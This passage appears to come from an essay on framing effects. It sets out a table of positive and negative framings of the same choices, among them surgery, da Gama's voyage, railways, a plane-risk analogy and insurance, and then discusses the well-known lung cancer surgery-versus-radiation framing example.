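| Surgery | The operation could give a dying patient many more years. | The operation could kill the patient today, and in the AI version it would kill everyone else too. |
| Voyages | Da Gama's crew opened a sea route to India. | About half of da Gama's crew or more died, while the sponsors stayed at home. |
| Past technologies | People feared railways, which then made them richer. | Railways killed people before engineers and inspectors made them safer. |
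| Plane | Half the engineers see at least a 10 percent chance of a crash. | Half the engineers see at most a 90 percent chance of arriving, and staying behind may be dangerous. |
| Insurance | A small yearly payment protects a family from ruin. | Most families pay every year and never have a fire. |

Someone whose verdict changes between the two versions should go back to the seven questions and find which answer they overlooked. Even careful readers will sometimes find the choice hard. In the lung cancer example, surgery leaves 12 more patients alive after five years than radiation does, but it kills 10 during treatment. A patient who has heard the numbers both ways still has to decide whether to take that chance.
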